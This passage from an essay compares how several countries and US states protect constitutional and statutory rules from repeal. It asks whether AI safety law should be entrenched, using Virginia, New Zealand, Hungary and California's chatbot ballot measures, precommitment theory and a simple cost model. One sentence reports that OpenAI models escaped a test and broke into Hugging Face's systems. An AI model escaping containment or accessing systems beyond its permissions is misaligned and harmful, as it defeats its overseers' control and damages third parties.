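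| Norway | A member submits the proposal, with no vote | Two thirds of votes cast, with two thirds of members present | No | None |
| Netherlands | Majority of votes cast in both houses | Two thirds of votes cast in both houses | No | None |
| Virginia | Majority of all members of both houses | The same | Yes, simple majority | Two thirds of all members of both houses call a convention |
| Pennsylvania | Majority of all members of both houses | The same | Yes, simple majority | In a major emergency, two thirds of all members of both houses, then a referendum |
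| Delaware | Two thirds of all members of both houses | The same | No | Two thirds of both houses, then the voters, call a convention |

Finland has the most useful variation for a fast-moving subject, because a large enough majority there can skip the election, which no majority in Sweden can do for fundamental law. In a full chamber of 200 members, 167 votes are enough. Finland's parliament used this route in 2018 to relax the constitutional secrecy of communications, so that it could pass new intelligence-gathering laws without waiting for the 2019 election. A Finnish clause on AI could change within weeks if nearly everyone agreed. Otherwise, the change would have to wait for an election, as in Sweden.

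Norway's amendment rule helps with a different problem, that a clause's wording may be outdated by the time of the final vote. Because the parliament takes no vote before the election, members can submit several versions of the same amendment, and the new parliament chooses among them. Members could submit an AI clause in three wordings, one of which might still fit the technology when the new parliament votes. However, voters know less about what they are endorsing, since a proposal from one member may have no real support. Members also cannot submit amendments in the last year of a four-year term.

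Denmark shows the risk of adding hurdles. In 1939 nearly 92 per cent of those voting in a referendum approved a new constitution, but it failed because they made up 44.5 per cent of the electorate and the law required 45. Denmark lowered the threshold to 40 per cent in 1953 and has not changed its constitution since. An AI clause in such a constitution would be very safe from repeal but also almost impossible to correct.

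Unlike Sweden, the Netherlands has a well-known case of an amendment being defeated at the second vote. A proposal to let voters overturn laws by referendum passed its first reading before the 1998 election. In May 1999 it needed 50 of the 75 votes in the Senate and got 49, after Hans Wiegel, a senator from one of the governing parties, voted against it. The supermajority requirement stopped it, since its supporters still had a comfortable ordinary majority after the election.

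### Virginia's vote during an election

In the autumn of 2025, Virginia's General Assembly raised the question of when an election begins. Its Democratic majority wanted to redraw the state's congressional districts before the November 2026 elections, in response to Republicans redrawing maps in other states. Voters had given the job of drawing districts to a bipartisan commission in 2020, so the legislature needed a constitutional amendment to suspend that arrangement. The existing map split the 11 seats six to five between the parties, and the new one would probably have split them ten to one.

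The Assembly first approved the amendment on 31 October 2025, on a party-line vote. The election for the House of Delegates, its lower house, ended on 4 November, and the new Assembly approved the amendment again in its 2026 session. But early voting had begun on 19 September, and by 31 October more than 1.3 million people, about 40 per cent of the eventual total, had cast their ballots.

Virginia Republicans had challenged the procedure in court, and a Tazewell County judge ruled in January 2026 that the amendment could not go to the voters. Virginia's Supreme Court let the referendum proceed and postponed its decision. The amendment passed on 21 April with 51.7 per cent of the vote. On 8 May the court annulled the result, four to three.

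In the majority opinion in *Scott v. McDougle*, Kelsey (2026) reasoned from the purpose of the rule. Voters get an indirect say on an amendment when they choose the delegates who will vote on it a second time, and a direct say in the referendum. People who voted before 31 October had lost their indirect say because they could not have known that an amendment was coming. The state's lawyers argued that "general election" meant only Election Day, but accepted at the hearing that, on their reading, the Assembly could have voted at any time before that day. The majority also noted that the Assembly had sent voters 63 amendments since 1971, and that the state could not name one that the Assembly had first passed after voting had started.

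The three dissenting judges relied on the wording. According to Ballotpedia's *Virginia Supreme Court voids election results for Virginia redistricting referendum* (2026), Chief Justice Cleo Powell pointed out that state law defines a general election as one held on a particular Tuesday in November and describes early voting as taking place before an election. A single day is also easier to apply than a period whose start the legislature can move by changing the early voting rules. Leaving the term undefined is a problem because both readings are reasonable.

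The litigation ended a week later, on 15 May, when the US Supreme Court declined to intervene (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects bid to restore Virginia congressional map favoring Democrats*). The governor's office had already confirmed that Virginia would vote in its existing districts, which date from 2021. Because they had given only four days' notice, the Democrats could not use their new map in the 2026 elections. An amendment that started again in 2026 would have to wait for the House of Delegates election of November 2027 and a second vote in 2028.

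Virginia's constitution of 1870 guarded against this by requiring the state to publish a proposed amendment three months before the intervening election. The constitution of 1971 dropped the requirement, partly because nobody was sure what counted as publication. Sweden's new four-month limit serves the same purpose. Under such a limit, Virginia's Assembly would have had to vote by 4 July 2025, eleven weeks before voting began. A legislature that copies the Swedish rule should count its deadline back from the first day of voting, because early voting periods can change.

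Virginia's courts do not rule on an amendment's procedure until the voters have decided. If courts reviewed a repeal of AI duties in the same order, a company might dismantle its testing programme after the vote and learn weeks or months later that the duties had never lapsed. A court, or a committee like Sweden's, could prevent that by ruling on the timetable before the second vote.

Virginia's constitution still lets two thirds of both houses bypass the election by calling a convention to propose amendments. In 1969 members considered letting a simple majority call one, but a delegate named Slaughter persuaded them to keep the two-thirds requirement by arguing that a convention was the quicker method. According to a footnote in Kelsey, fifteen states keep some form of the two-session requirement. A protected AI clause is legally possible in those states today if its supporters can get it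 through two sessions of the legislature and usually a referendum as well.

### New Zealand's 60 per cent clause

Like Britain, New Zealand has no supreme constitution, but since 1956 its parliament has required either 75 per cent of all members or a majority in a referendum to change certain electoral rules, such as the voting age and the secret ballot. This requirement does not apply to the section that imposes it, so a simple majority could in theory repeal that section first. No party has tried to do so, and the rule holds because both main parties support it.

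In November 2022 the Labour government was passing a law to move water services from local councils to four large public bodies. Eugenie Sage, a Green member, proposed that parliament should need the votes of 60 per cent of its members to allow those bodies to sell their assets. Labour and the Greens voted for the change late in the process, while parliament was sitting under urgency, and few people noticed at first.

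The choice of 60 per cent was practical. Under Parliament's rules, a provision that demands a supermajority must itself pass by that supermajority. Labour and the Greens together had about 62 per cent of the seats, enough for a 60 per cent threshold but far too few for 75. New Zealand therefore already had the rule recommended earlier to stop a low majority from imposing a high one, but it did not prevent the quarrel.

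Constitutional lawyers, including many who did not want the water system sold, objected to the clause within days. They argued that parliament had reserved such protection for election rules, and that any government with 60 per cent of the votes in parliament could now protect whatever policy it liked, which would lead the next government to do the same. In early December the government called the clause a mistake, and parliament removed it before passing the law.

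Labour lost the 2023 election, and in February 2024 the new coalition, which held 68 of 123 seats (55 per cent), repealed the whole water reform by a simple majority. If the clause had survived and the coalition had accepted it as binding, the ban on sales would have stayed in force after the rest of the law was repealed.

A duty on AI developers would run into the same objection. Public ownership of water had wide support in New Zealand, probably wider than any particular AI rule has anywhere, and lawyers who shared the aim still thought the method improper. A provision creating an independent inspector might look more like a rule of the political system and so be easier to defend. The protection would also need a genuine debate, because a clause that two allied parties add at a late stage has very little standing once their opponents take power.

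### Hungary's cardinal laws

Hungary has gone furthest in requiring a supermajority to change ordinary policy. Its constitution, the Fundamental Law, in force since 2012, lists dozens of subjects that parliament must regulate by "cardinal" acts. Adopting or changing one requires the votes of two thirds of the members present. The subjects include family policy, the pension system and the basic rules of taxation, as well as the courts, the media and elections.

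Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won just over two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and adopted a new constitution a year later, with no election in between. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, accepted that some laws may require a two-thirds majority but criticised how much the new constitution placed under that requirement. It argued that elections lose their meaning if a new majority cannot change economic and social policy.

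Hungary's cardinal laws also protected officeholders. Parliament elects the chief prosecutor by a two-thirds vote for nine years, and a prosecutor whose term has ended stays on until two thirds agree on a successor. As the previous section suggested, the same rule could keep an AI authority's board from going empty. In Hungary, however, it let a third of the members keep an ally of the former government in office indefinitely. Drafters who want the safeguard should probably limit the extension to about a year.

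The April 2026 election removed the obstacle. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won more than two thirds of the 199 seats, which let it rewrite the cardinal laws and the constitution without any other party's consent. With 120 seats, about a dozen short of two thirds, it could have formed a government but would have needed Fidesz's help to change the rules that Fidesz had written.

Hungary's electoral system makes two-thirds majorities likely. In 2014 Fidesz won exactly 133 seats, the minimum for two thirds, with about 45 per cent of the party-list vote. In Britain, Labour won 411 of 650 seats in 2024 with about 34 per cent of the vote, 23 seats short of two thirds. Sweden distributes seats roughly in proportion to votes, so the 233 members who make up two thirds of its parliament represent roughly two thirds of voters. A two-thirds rule would give little assurance of broad consent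 in a country with an electoral system like Hungary's or Britain's, which would have more reason to copy Sweden's requirement of an election between the two votes. Hungary had no such requirement to slow down a party with two thirds of the seats.

### How California protects laws that voters pass

California offers the closest equivalent to Swedish-style protection for AI rules, and campaigners came close to using it in 2026. Its voters can pass statutes through ballot measures called initiatives. The state legislature cannot change such a statute without voter approval unless the measure allows it to. Drafters can therefore choose how hard their law will be to amend, and the measure needs only a simple majority of votes to pass.

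In 2020 two measures used this freedom in opposite ways. Proposition 22, which let companies such as Uber and DoorDash treat their drivers as contractors, allowed the legislature to amend it only by a seven-eighths vote of each house. Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it, allowed amendments by a simple majority of each house, as long as they further its purpose of protecting privacy. Proposition 24's arrangement is a one-way rule. Legislators have amended the privacy law several times since, but a bill to remove its main protections would have to go to the voters.

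Two measures on children and chatbots followed in 2025, both intended for the November 2026 ballot. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed the stricter one in October, shortly after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill the group supported. Its measure would have barred minors from using certain chatbots and let families claim damages. OpenAI filed its own measure in December. According to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, each provided that the measure with more votes would cancel the other. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced that they had merged their efforts into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

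Their amendment clauses differed as much as their contents.

| Measure | Changes the legislature could make without a new popular vote |
| --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, October 2025 | By a simple majority, with the governor's signature |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | By two thirds, with the governor's signature |
| Joint measure, January 2026 | By two thirds of all members of each house, with the governor's signature, and only if consistent with the measure's purposes and furthering them |

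The merged proposal took its substance from both sides and its two-thirds threshold from OpenAI's filing. It was formally an amendment to that filing and kept the same number. The threshold would have required the votes of 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators, so 14 senators could have stopped any change by voting no or staying away.

### What the joint measure would have fixed in place

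The joint measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and submit to independent audits, according to the filed text published by the California Attorney General. It would also have banned targeted advertising to children and barred companies from selling children's data without a parent's consent. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country.

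It also limited those duties, and the two-thirds rule would have protected the limits equally. "Severe harm" meant significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Only the attorney general could enforce the main provisions, with penalties of up to $1,000 for each violation, or $10,000 for wilful ones. The full audit reports would have stayed confidential. If legislators found $1,000 too small to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, they would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate to raise the penalty.

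In a letter to legislators on 4 February 2026, eight advocates for children and for tech accountability argued that the amendment clause would give AI developers certainty at the expense of the public, because new risks might emerge after the measure passed (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They also objected to the measure's limits on lawsuits and its narrow definition of harm, which left out mental distress. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told reporters that "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

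Steve Padilla, the state senator behind California's first chatbot law, had welcomed the merger as a breakthrough but shared the concern. He told CalMatters that the measure would create "an unnecessarily high-bar to revise and update that law". The measure's official title called it an "Initiative statute", although CalMatters described it as a constitutional amendment, which would have been even harder to change. Padilla's objection also applies, though less strongly, to a statute with a two-thirds clause.

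Senator Padilla had been angrier about OpenAI's original version, which reused the language of his own law, Senate Bill 243. Newsom had signed that law in October 2025, and a simple majority could amend it. Padilla's office accused Silicon Valley of trying to "freeze" future safety rules, and said that the law had only ever been a first step. A company that expects stricter rules can ask voters to approve the present ones, which sound reasonable, and so raise the majority needed to strengthen them. Anyone designing a rule to protect safety law has to account for this tactic.

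The clause could be defended on the grounds that legislators face heavy lobbying from an industry that employs many Californians, and the two-thirds rule would have made it much harder to weaken the law quietly. The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes would have ruled out most weakening even with two-thirds support. Democrats held more than two thirds of both houses in 2026, so a united party could have strengthened the law at any time. A simple majority of the legislature could also have put any change to the voters at a later election.

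These points would be stronger if the purposes had been clearer. The stated purposes included protecting children, but also "encouraging new innovations" and a balanced approach that supports economic growth. If the legislature had amended the definition of severe harm in 2028 to include mental distress, a developer could have sued, arguing that the change upset the balance voters had approved. A judge would then have had to decide what a short list of general aims implied. The letter of February 2026 predicted extensive litigation on this question.

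A purpose clause with a simple majority would have kept most of the protection while letting legislators respond to new dangers. Any weakening would have gone back to the voters, as it does for privacy under Proposition 24. Common Sense Media's first measure required only a simple majority. In the joint measure, the purpose clause already forbids weakening the law, so the two-thirds requirement adds protection only if judges read the purposes loosely. In practice, that requirement would mostly have hindered attempts to make the law stricter.

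### How the campaign ended in an ordinary statute

The joint measure needed 546,651 valid signatures. The state cleared it for signature gathering in February 2026, the last step recorded in Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. In March, a coalition of child safety and technology groups asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. EPIC (2026), one of the signatories, argued that the measure would entrench protections that were too narrow and let a company write the rules for harms it was responsible for.

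Initiatives in California often serve as a bargaining tool. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) note in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* that only 19 per cent of proposed initiatives since 1911 have collected enough signatures. They also note that since about 2014 sponsors have been able to withdraw a measure in return for a legislative compromise. Common Sense Media said on the day of the merger that it would use whichever route worked, "by quick action in the legislature or by the voters in November".

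California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1119, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had negotiated with the bill's authors, according to Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

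Much of the law resembles the joint measure, including its requirements for age checks, parental controls, crisis support and limits on advertising to children. But it goes further, as the critics had wanted, in that companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates users from family and friends. The law also sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

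California's rules for chatbots thus went in eight months from a text that limited severe harm to physical injury to one that covers mental health. Under the joint measure's clause, the same change would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses and perhaps a lawsuit. The new law lacks that protection, so a later legislature can weaken it by simple majority with the governor's signature, and the companies that helped write it will still be able to lobby legislators.

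In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, the state's safety law for the most advanced models, which the company had once opposed. The request came after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Senate Bill 53 is an ordinary statute, so legislators could take up the request at once. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a chatbot law that would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses for a change of that kind.

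California's voters could still give an AI safety law the protection that Proposition 24 gives to privacy. A ballot measure could create an inspection authority whose powers the legislature could expand by a simple majority but reduce only with voters' approval. Statewide elections come every two years, so a legislature that wanted to weaken the authority would normally wait less than two years for voters to decide that question alone.

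## Arguments for and against binding later majorities on AI

Under such a ballot measure, California's legislators could not weaken AI oversight on their own, even if most of them came to see it as a mistake. Anyone who wants to restrict later majorities in this way, in California or Sweden, has to defend four premises.

1. Unregulated AI could do some harm that nobody can undo.
2. A majority may repeal safeguards under short-term commercial or geopolitical pressure.
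3. An election between two votes gives voters a real say before a repeal takes effect.
4. The expected harm of a hasty repeal is greater than that of keeping a bad rule too long.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If a parliament repeals a testing duty, the next one can restore it, but nobody can recall the model weights that developers published in between, including those of models that would have failed a test of whether they help people build weapons. A tax cut is easier to reverse, because the next parliament can restore the tax and the state loses only some revenue.

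Most AI rules guard against harms that can be at least partly repaired. A company that wrongly rejects a job applicant can reconsider, and a court can award damages. The first premise therefore supports protecting a short list of duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, but gives little reason to protect a whole AI act.

A harder objection for a small country is that the harm may start abroad. A Swedish testing duty would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights online. A company might accept the duty to keep Swedish customers, but a developer that gives its model away doesn't need them. The premise that a domestic law can prevent the harm is much stronger in places where leading developers work, such as California, than in Sweden.

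### Short-term pressure and the story of Ulysses

*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster, describes precommitment, in which someone who foresees a moment of weakness removes an option in advance. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster suggested that democracies do something similar through independent central banks and regular elections. On this view, a parliament precommits when it protects AI testing now because it expects to be tempted to abandon it when a rival country pulls ahead.

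Elster later doubted that societies bind themselves. In *Preface and Acknowledgments* (Elster 2000), which opens a later book, he credits the change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors want to bind only other people. Elster finds this too strong, but closer to the truth than his old view.

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster gives two examples of constitutional rules that bind others rather than the people who make them. In 1789 Louis XVI threatened France's constituent assembly with troops, and the constitution of 1791 then kept his regiments about 59 kilometres from the legislature unless it agreed otherwise. The king had no part in that decision, so the assembly was binding him, not itself. Elster also imagines a constituent assembly in which 51 per cent favour strong property rights but expect to become a minority, so they write those rights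 into the constitution and require 67 per cent to remove them. He doesn't count this as self-binding either, because the majority is binding its opponents.

By this standard, the Swedish reform of 2026 is arguably self-binding, since both the Social Democrats and the Moderates voted for a rule that will restrain the governments they hope to lead. An AI clause passed by a narrow majority that expected to lose office would not meet the standard.

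Elster still sees some use in the idea. He thinks that requiring two successive parliaments to approve an amendment may cure what economists call time inconsistency, a change of preference that comes merely from the moment of choice drawing near. He is sure, though, that nobody adopted the requirement for that purpose.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses more completely. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out Waldron's argument before answering it. In that argument, Ulysses is one man who knows in advance which of his two states of mind to trust, but a society contains people with lasting, good-faith disagreements. A later majority's vote to end AI inspections may only mean that opinion has shifted, and there is no reason to treat the earlier majority's view as the society's true one. Ulysses's crew also follow an exact instruction,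 whereas judges applying a broad constitutional principle must decide for themselves what it requires.

Waldron argues for majority rule on the ground that it treats people as equals. He calls giving equal weight to individual votes "a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber, *Democracy and Disagreement*, 2002). Under Sweden's new rule, 117 members can defeat 232, so each vote against an amendment counts about twice as much as a vote for it.

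Waldron accepts that societies sometimes panic. According to Kis, he thinks a delaying procedure could easily deal with these panics and leave majority rule intact. The Swedish rule that applies until April 2027 works roughly this way, because a simple majority can still amend the constitution if it survives an election. His argument for majority rule therefore counts much more against the two-thirds requirement than against the delay, although almost five years is a long wait for a panic to pass.

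Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also rule out parliaments, which Waldron supports. Representatives are a tiny part of the population, they may disagree with most citizens, and they don't take binding instructions. Kis argues that people can choose to bind themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions, even if they don't expect to become irrational later. By this argument, supporters of protecting AI safety law have to show that two votes with an election between them would distinguish good repeals from bad ones better than a single vote does, but they don't have to show that the next majority will be greedy or frightened.

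The recent reversals of AI laws don't settle whether the second premise is true. In Colorado, the law's own sponsors replaced it after two years of pressure. A legislator who hears from companies that a duty is unworkable may be giving in to them, learning from them, or both. Geopolitical pressure may not be short-term either. If a rival country is still ahead after the election, the rule will only have postponed the repeal.

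A parliament can also pass a bad AI law in a panic, for instance within weeks of an accident. If that law is then protected from rapid repeal, its mistakes take longer to correct. Sweden avoids this problem for its fundamental laws by requiring the same two votes to adopt a provision as to remove it.

### What the election adds

According to the Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet), the Swedish government believes that an election before the final decision strengthens the democratic legitimacy of a constitutional reform. But few voters are likely to choose a party because of its position on AI inspections, and a party that plans a repeal can avoid mentioning it during the campaign.

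The Swedish procedure partly addresses this, because the first vote fixes the text and shows which parties support it. Journalists and opponents then have at least four months to explain what the repeal would do. A company that wants the repeal can campaign for it over the same period, perhaps with more money.

An election also can't give consent on behalf of later voters. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends precommitment against Waldron's point that a policy adopted by democratic vote can still be undemocratic. Suppose Swedes approve an AI clause at the 2030 election. If the only barrier to repeal were a delay, the voters of 2050 could remove the clause by twice electing a majority that favors repeal. The two-thirds rule could still prevent them from removing it.

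The third premise is easier to defend if it requires only that the election make a mistaken repeal less likely to succeed than a sound one. How much less likely it needs to be depends on how much harm would come from passing a mistaken repeal and from blocking a sound one.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed repeal is a mistake, H the yearly harm from a mistaken repeal, C the yearly harm from keeping a bad rule, and T the delay in years. Assume at first that the repeal always goes through after the delay.

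If the repeal is a mistake, the delay prevents harm of H × T. If the repeal is right, the delay costs C × T. The expected benefit is therefore pHT and the expected cost is (1 − p)CT. Dividing both by T shows that delay pays when

pH > C(1 − p), or equivalently p > C / (H + C).

Schauer, a legal scholar, describes a similar comparison between the expected harm of empowering bad officials to make bad decisions and the expected harm of stopping good officials from making good ones.

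Suppose a mistaken repeal would do 600 million kronor of harm a year, and keeping a bad rule would cost 100 million a year. Delaying repeal then has an expected net benefit if the chance that the repeal is a mistake is above about 14 per cent. A three-year delay has an expected net benefit of 120 million kronor if that chance is 20 per cent, and an expected net cost of 90 million if it is 10 per cent.

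The condition does not depend on the length of the delay, so a longer delay increases the possible gains and losses without changing whether delay is worthwhile. This holds only if H and C stay constant. If a rule becomes more burdensome each year as the technology changes, a one-year delay may be worthwhile even when a four-year delay is not.

**Irreversible harm** raises the expected damage from a mistaken repeal. Suppose each year without the rule adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does 50 billion kronor of permanent damage. This adds 500 million a year in expected damage and brings H to 1,100 million. Delay is then worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake is only 10 per cent. But a bad rule can also do permanent harm. If it keeps a medical tool off the market, some patients may die who would have lived. If those deaths add 500 million a year to C, delay is worthwhile only if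 the chance of a mistake exceeds 35 per cent.

Expected values also leave out the advantage of learning before acting. If parliament waits a year and finds the rule useless, it can still repeal it, but if it repeals a rule that proves necessary, restoring the rule won't recall the models that developers released in the meantime. Waiting is worth more when parliament is likely to have better evidence after the election.

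The chance that a proposed repeal is a mistake, p, depends on how likely the rule was to be good in the first place. For example, over one parliamentary term, a government might have a 10 per cent chance of proposing to repeal a good rule and a 40 per cent chance of proposing to repeal a bad one. If the rule had a 70 per cent chance of being good, p is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 37 per cent. If that chance was only 30 per cent, p is just under 10 per cent.

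| Case | p | H | C | pH | C(1 − p) | Does delay pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 20% | 600 | 100 | 120 | 80 | Yes |
| Repeal probably right | 10% | 600 | 100 | 60 | 90 | No |
| Same, with irreversible harm from repeal | 10% | 1,100 | 100 | 110 | 90 | Yes |
| Same, with irreversible harm on both sides | 10% | 1,100 | 600 | 110 | 540 | No |
| First rule 70 per cent likely to be good | 37% | 600 | 100 | 221 | 63 | Yes |
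| First rule 30 per cent likely to be good | 10% | 600 | 100 | 58 | 90 | No |

*H, C and the two products are in millions of kronor a year. The last two rows use unrounded values of p.*

The models an AI rule describes may change within months, so the rule can go from a 70 per cent chance of being good to a 30 per cent chance without anyone amending it. The case for delaying its amendment or repeal is then strongest soon after parliament adopts it and weakens each year.

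So far the election has done nothing except take up time. Now let s be the chance that the new parliament drops a mistaken repeal and r the chance that it drops a sound one, and suppose that either result lasts for L more years. The net benefit becomes

T[pH − (1 − p)C] + L[psH − (1 − p)rC].

In the second row of the table, a three-year delay loses 90 million kronor. If the election stops half of the mistaken repeals and a fifth of the sound ones, and the result lasts ten years, it adds 120 million, for a net gain of 30 million. If it stops half of both, it adds a loss of 150 million. An election that stops sound and mistaken repeals at the same rate therefore makes a delay that already loses money worse. A two-thirds requirement raises both s and r, and nobody knows which it would raise more for AI rules.

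Changing any law also has a cost. Gilbert (2019) argues in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that majorities change laws too readily because they ignore what the change costs the minority. Suppose 60 companies each gain 3 million kronor from a repeal, 40 companies that have built their business on the rule each lose 3 million, and every company spends 2 million on adapting. Each company in the majority gains 1 million after adapting and supports the repeal. Each company in the minority loses 5 million, so the group as a whole loses 140 million. Without the cost of adapting, the group would have gained 60 million.

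Gilbert's argument supports protecting AI rules that companies have spent heavily to follow. But he adds that some costs of adapting are the same for a small change as for a large one, so an outdated law needs one major change, while entrenchment encourages minor ones. His earlier article, *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, also finds that entrenchment makes the changes that do occur incremental. This matters for a fast-moving subject like AI, because a law that covers the wrong kind of system may need more than a minor change.

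The formula can't settle the fourth premise, because people disagree most about H. If C is 100 million kronor, someone who puts H at 50 million should want a delay only when the chance of a mistake is above 67 per cent, while someone who puts H at 10 billion should want one when the chance is above 1 per cent. Waldron's objection applies here too, since a parliament has no neutral expert to set H and must vote on it.

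### The dispute over entrenched statutes

Even if delay is worthwhile, one legislature may have no right to impose it on the next. Most American legal scholars hold that a legislature may not bind its successors by statute. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that legislatures should be allowed to do so, within constitutional limits.

A legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park can ban them and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Or it can replace the smooth paths with gravel, so that a later majority that wants cycling must pay to repave them. Both choices frustrate the later majority, yet nobody thinks the gravel is unconstitutional. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call the case for policing only formal entrenchment, such as the two-thirds rule, "uneasy".

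The comparison favours AI safeguards, because a repeal can also restrict later majorities. Posner and Vermeule note that a simple majority can already affect the future by, for example, closing departments and losing decades of expertise.

Two of the benefits claimed for entrenchment apply well to AI. Entrenchment lets a government make credible promises to companies and other countries, and it lets people plan around a stable law. A developer is more likely to spend money on a testing laboratory if it expects the testing requirement to last.

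They reply to the objection that a bad law would get stuck by arguing that legislatures have many dangerous powers, including taxation, that nobody proposes to remove. They concede more on new information, accepting that a later majority loses the chance to use what it has learned and that this loss must be weighed against the benefits of commitment case by case. They also note that Congress gives a statute an end date when a subject needs more flexibility than usual. By that reasoning, detailed AI duties look better suited to an end date than to entrenchment, while there is a stronger case for protecting an authority that can adapt its own methods.

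Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, replies that Posner and Vermeule's case for entrenchment is incoherent because it leaves open whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute against a later one. They do say they take no position on this. Sterk also argues that entrenchment can be unfair to later generations and that special interests can abuse it.

*Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran 2018) argues that the dispute has little practical importance in Washington, because each chamber of Congress sets its own procedure and a later Congress can therefore ignore an entrenching statute. Doran is more interested in "soft" entrenchment, which makes a change harder without forbidding it. In 2011, for example, Congress set spending caps for the next ten years, with automatic cuts if it exceeded them. Later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.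 An AI act could use the same method, but the example suggests it would barely slow a determined majority.

The objection about generations is much older. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but the dead have no power over it. From mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in just under 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that period. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and procedural checks could keep a majority from using it.

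Madison replied, in a passage that Posner and Vermeule quote, that "the most violent struggles" would break out as the expiry date approached. A protected AI clause could partly satisfy Jefferson if its special protection expired, perhaps after two parliamentary terms. Supporters would then have to win a new vote to keep the protection, but if they lost, the clause would remain in force as ordinary law.

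### Whether AI rules are constitutional matter

According to Marmor (2007), written constitutions exist to remove certain important moral and political decisions from ordinary lawmaking. Importance alone can't determine which decisions to remove, since parliaments decide by simple majority on defence budgets and hospitals, which are also important.

The rules of democracy have a special claim to protection from later majorities because a majority can change them to stay in power. If it postpones elections or takes the right to vote away from its opponents, they may never be able to reverse the change. Basic rights have a related claim, because a majority may be tempted to take them from a minority that can't outvote it. If a majority lowers a pension, by contrast, its opponents can campaign on the issue and restore the pension after the next election.

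AI safety law resembles the pension in most respects. People who lose a vote on testing can still speak, organise and win the next election. The people an untested model might harm are usually the whole public rather than an outnumbered minority. Developers are the smaller group, and they could argue that they need protection from the majority.

The resemblance doesn't hold where a repeal does irreversible harm, because winning the next election doesn't restore what people have lost. It might also not hold if a government used AI to watch its opponents or manipulate elections. But a constitution can directly forbid the state from doing these things without also protecting rules for private companies from repeal.

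A central bank is a closer comparison. Elster asks whether constitutions, instead of statutes, should regulate central banks, and Sweden already protects the Riksbank in the Instrument of Government. The usual argument for such protection is that governments of any party gain from low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. Loosening AI oversight could be similarly tempting, because it could bring investment now and accidents later. However, the public can judge a central bank by the inflation rate, and no comparable figure exists for an AI authority. That makes it harder to justify putting the AI authority beyond an ordinary majority's control.

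Elster also distinguishes between showing that a subject needs regulation and showing that the constitution, rather than a statute, should regulate it. Supporters of a clause have to do both but may conflate them. Most arguments about the dangers of AI support only the claim that regulation is needed.

The Swedish government rejected unamendable clauses, arguing that even basic rights sometimes need adjusting and that a constitution closed to change risks going out of date. It pointed out that a cross-party committee had just proposed changes to the chapter on rights. The parliamentary Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet) agreed, and recommended rejecting a motion by Moderate Party MP Ann-Sofie Alm for an inquiry into banning amendments that conflict with the system of government or basic human rights.

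If this is true of rights, which change slowly, it is more clearly true of duties that describe a technology. The argument doesn't rule out every AI clause, since the Swedish procedure allows amendment and the government was rejecting only an absolute ban on it. It does suggest entrenching only provisions that will rarely need adjusting. An authority's independence may qualify, but a list of tests its inspectors must run does not.

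Too much protection can also backfire. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government permanent. A government that can't amend an AI clause may cut the authority's funding or seek an emergency justification for suspending the duties. Both are less open than a repeal and harder for a later majority to correct.

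### Who gains from a protected first law

Seip's remark about binding others applies to both sides of the AI debate. Supporters of strict rules want to bind a future majority that may care less about safety, while a company that helps write a mild first law may want to bind one that cares more. OpenAI's original proposal for a California chatbot law, with its two-thirds requirement for amendments, showed how a company could do this.

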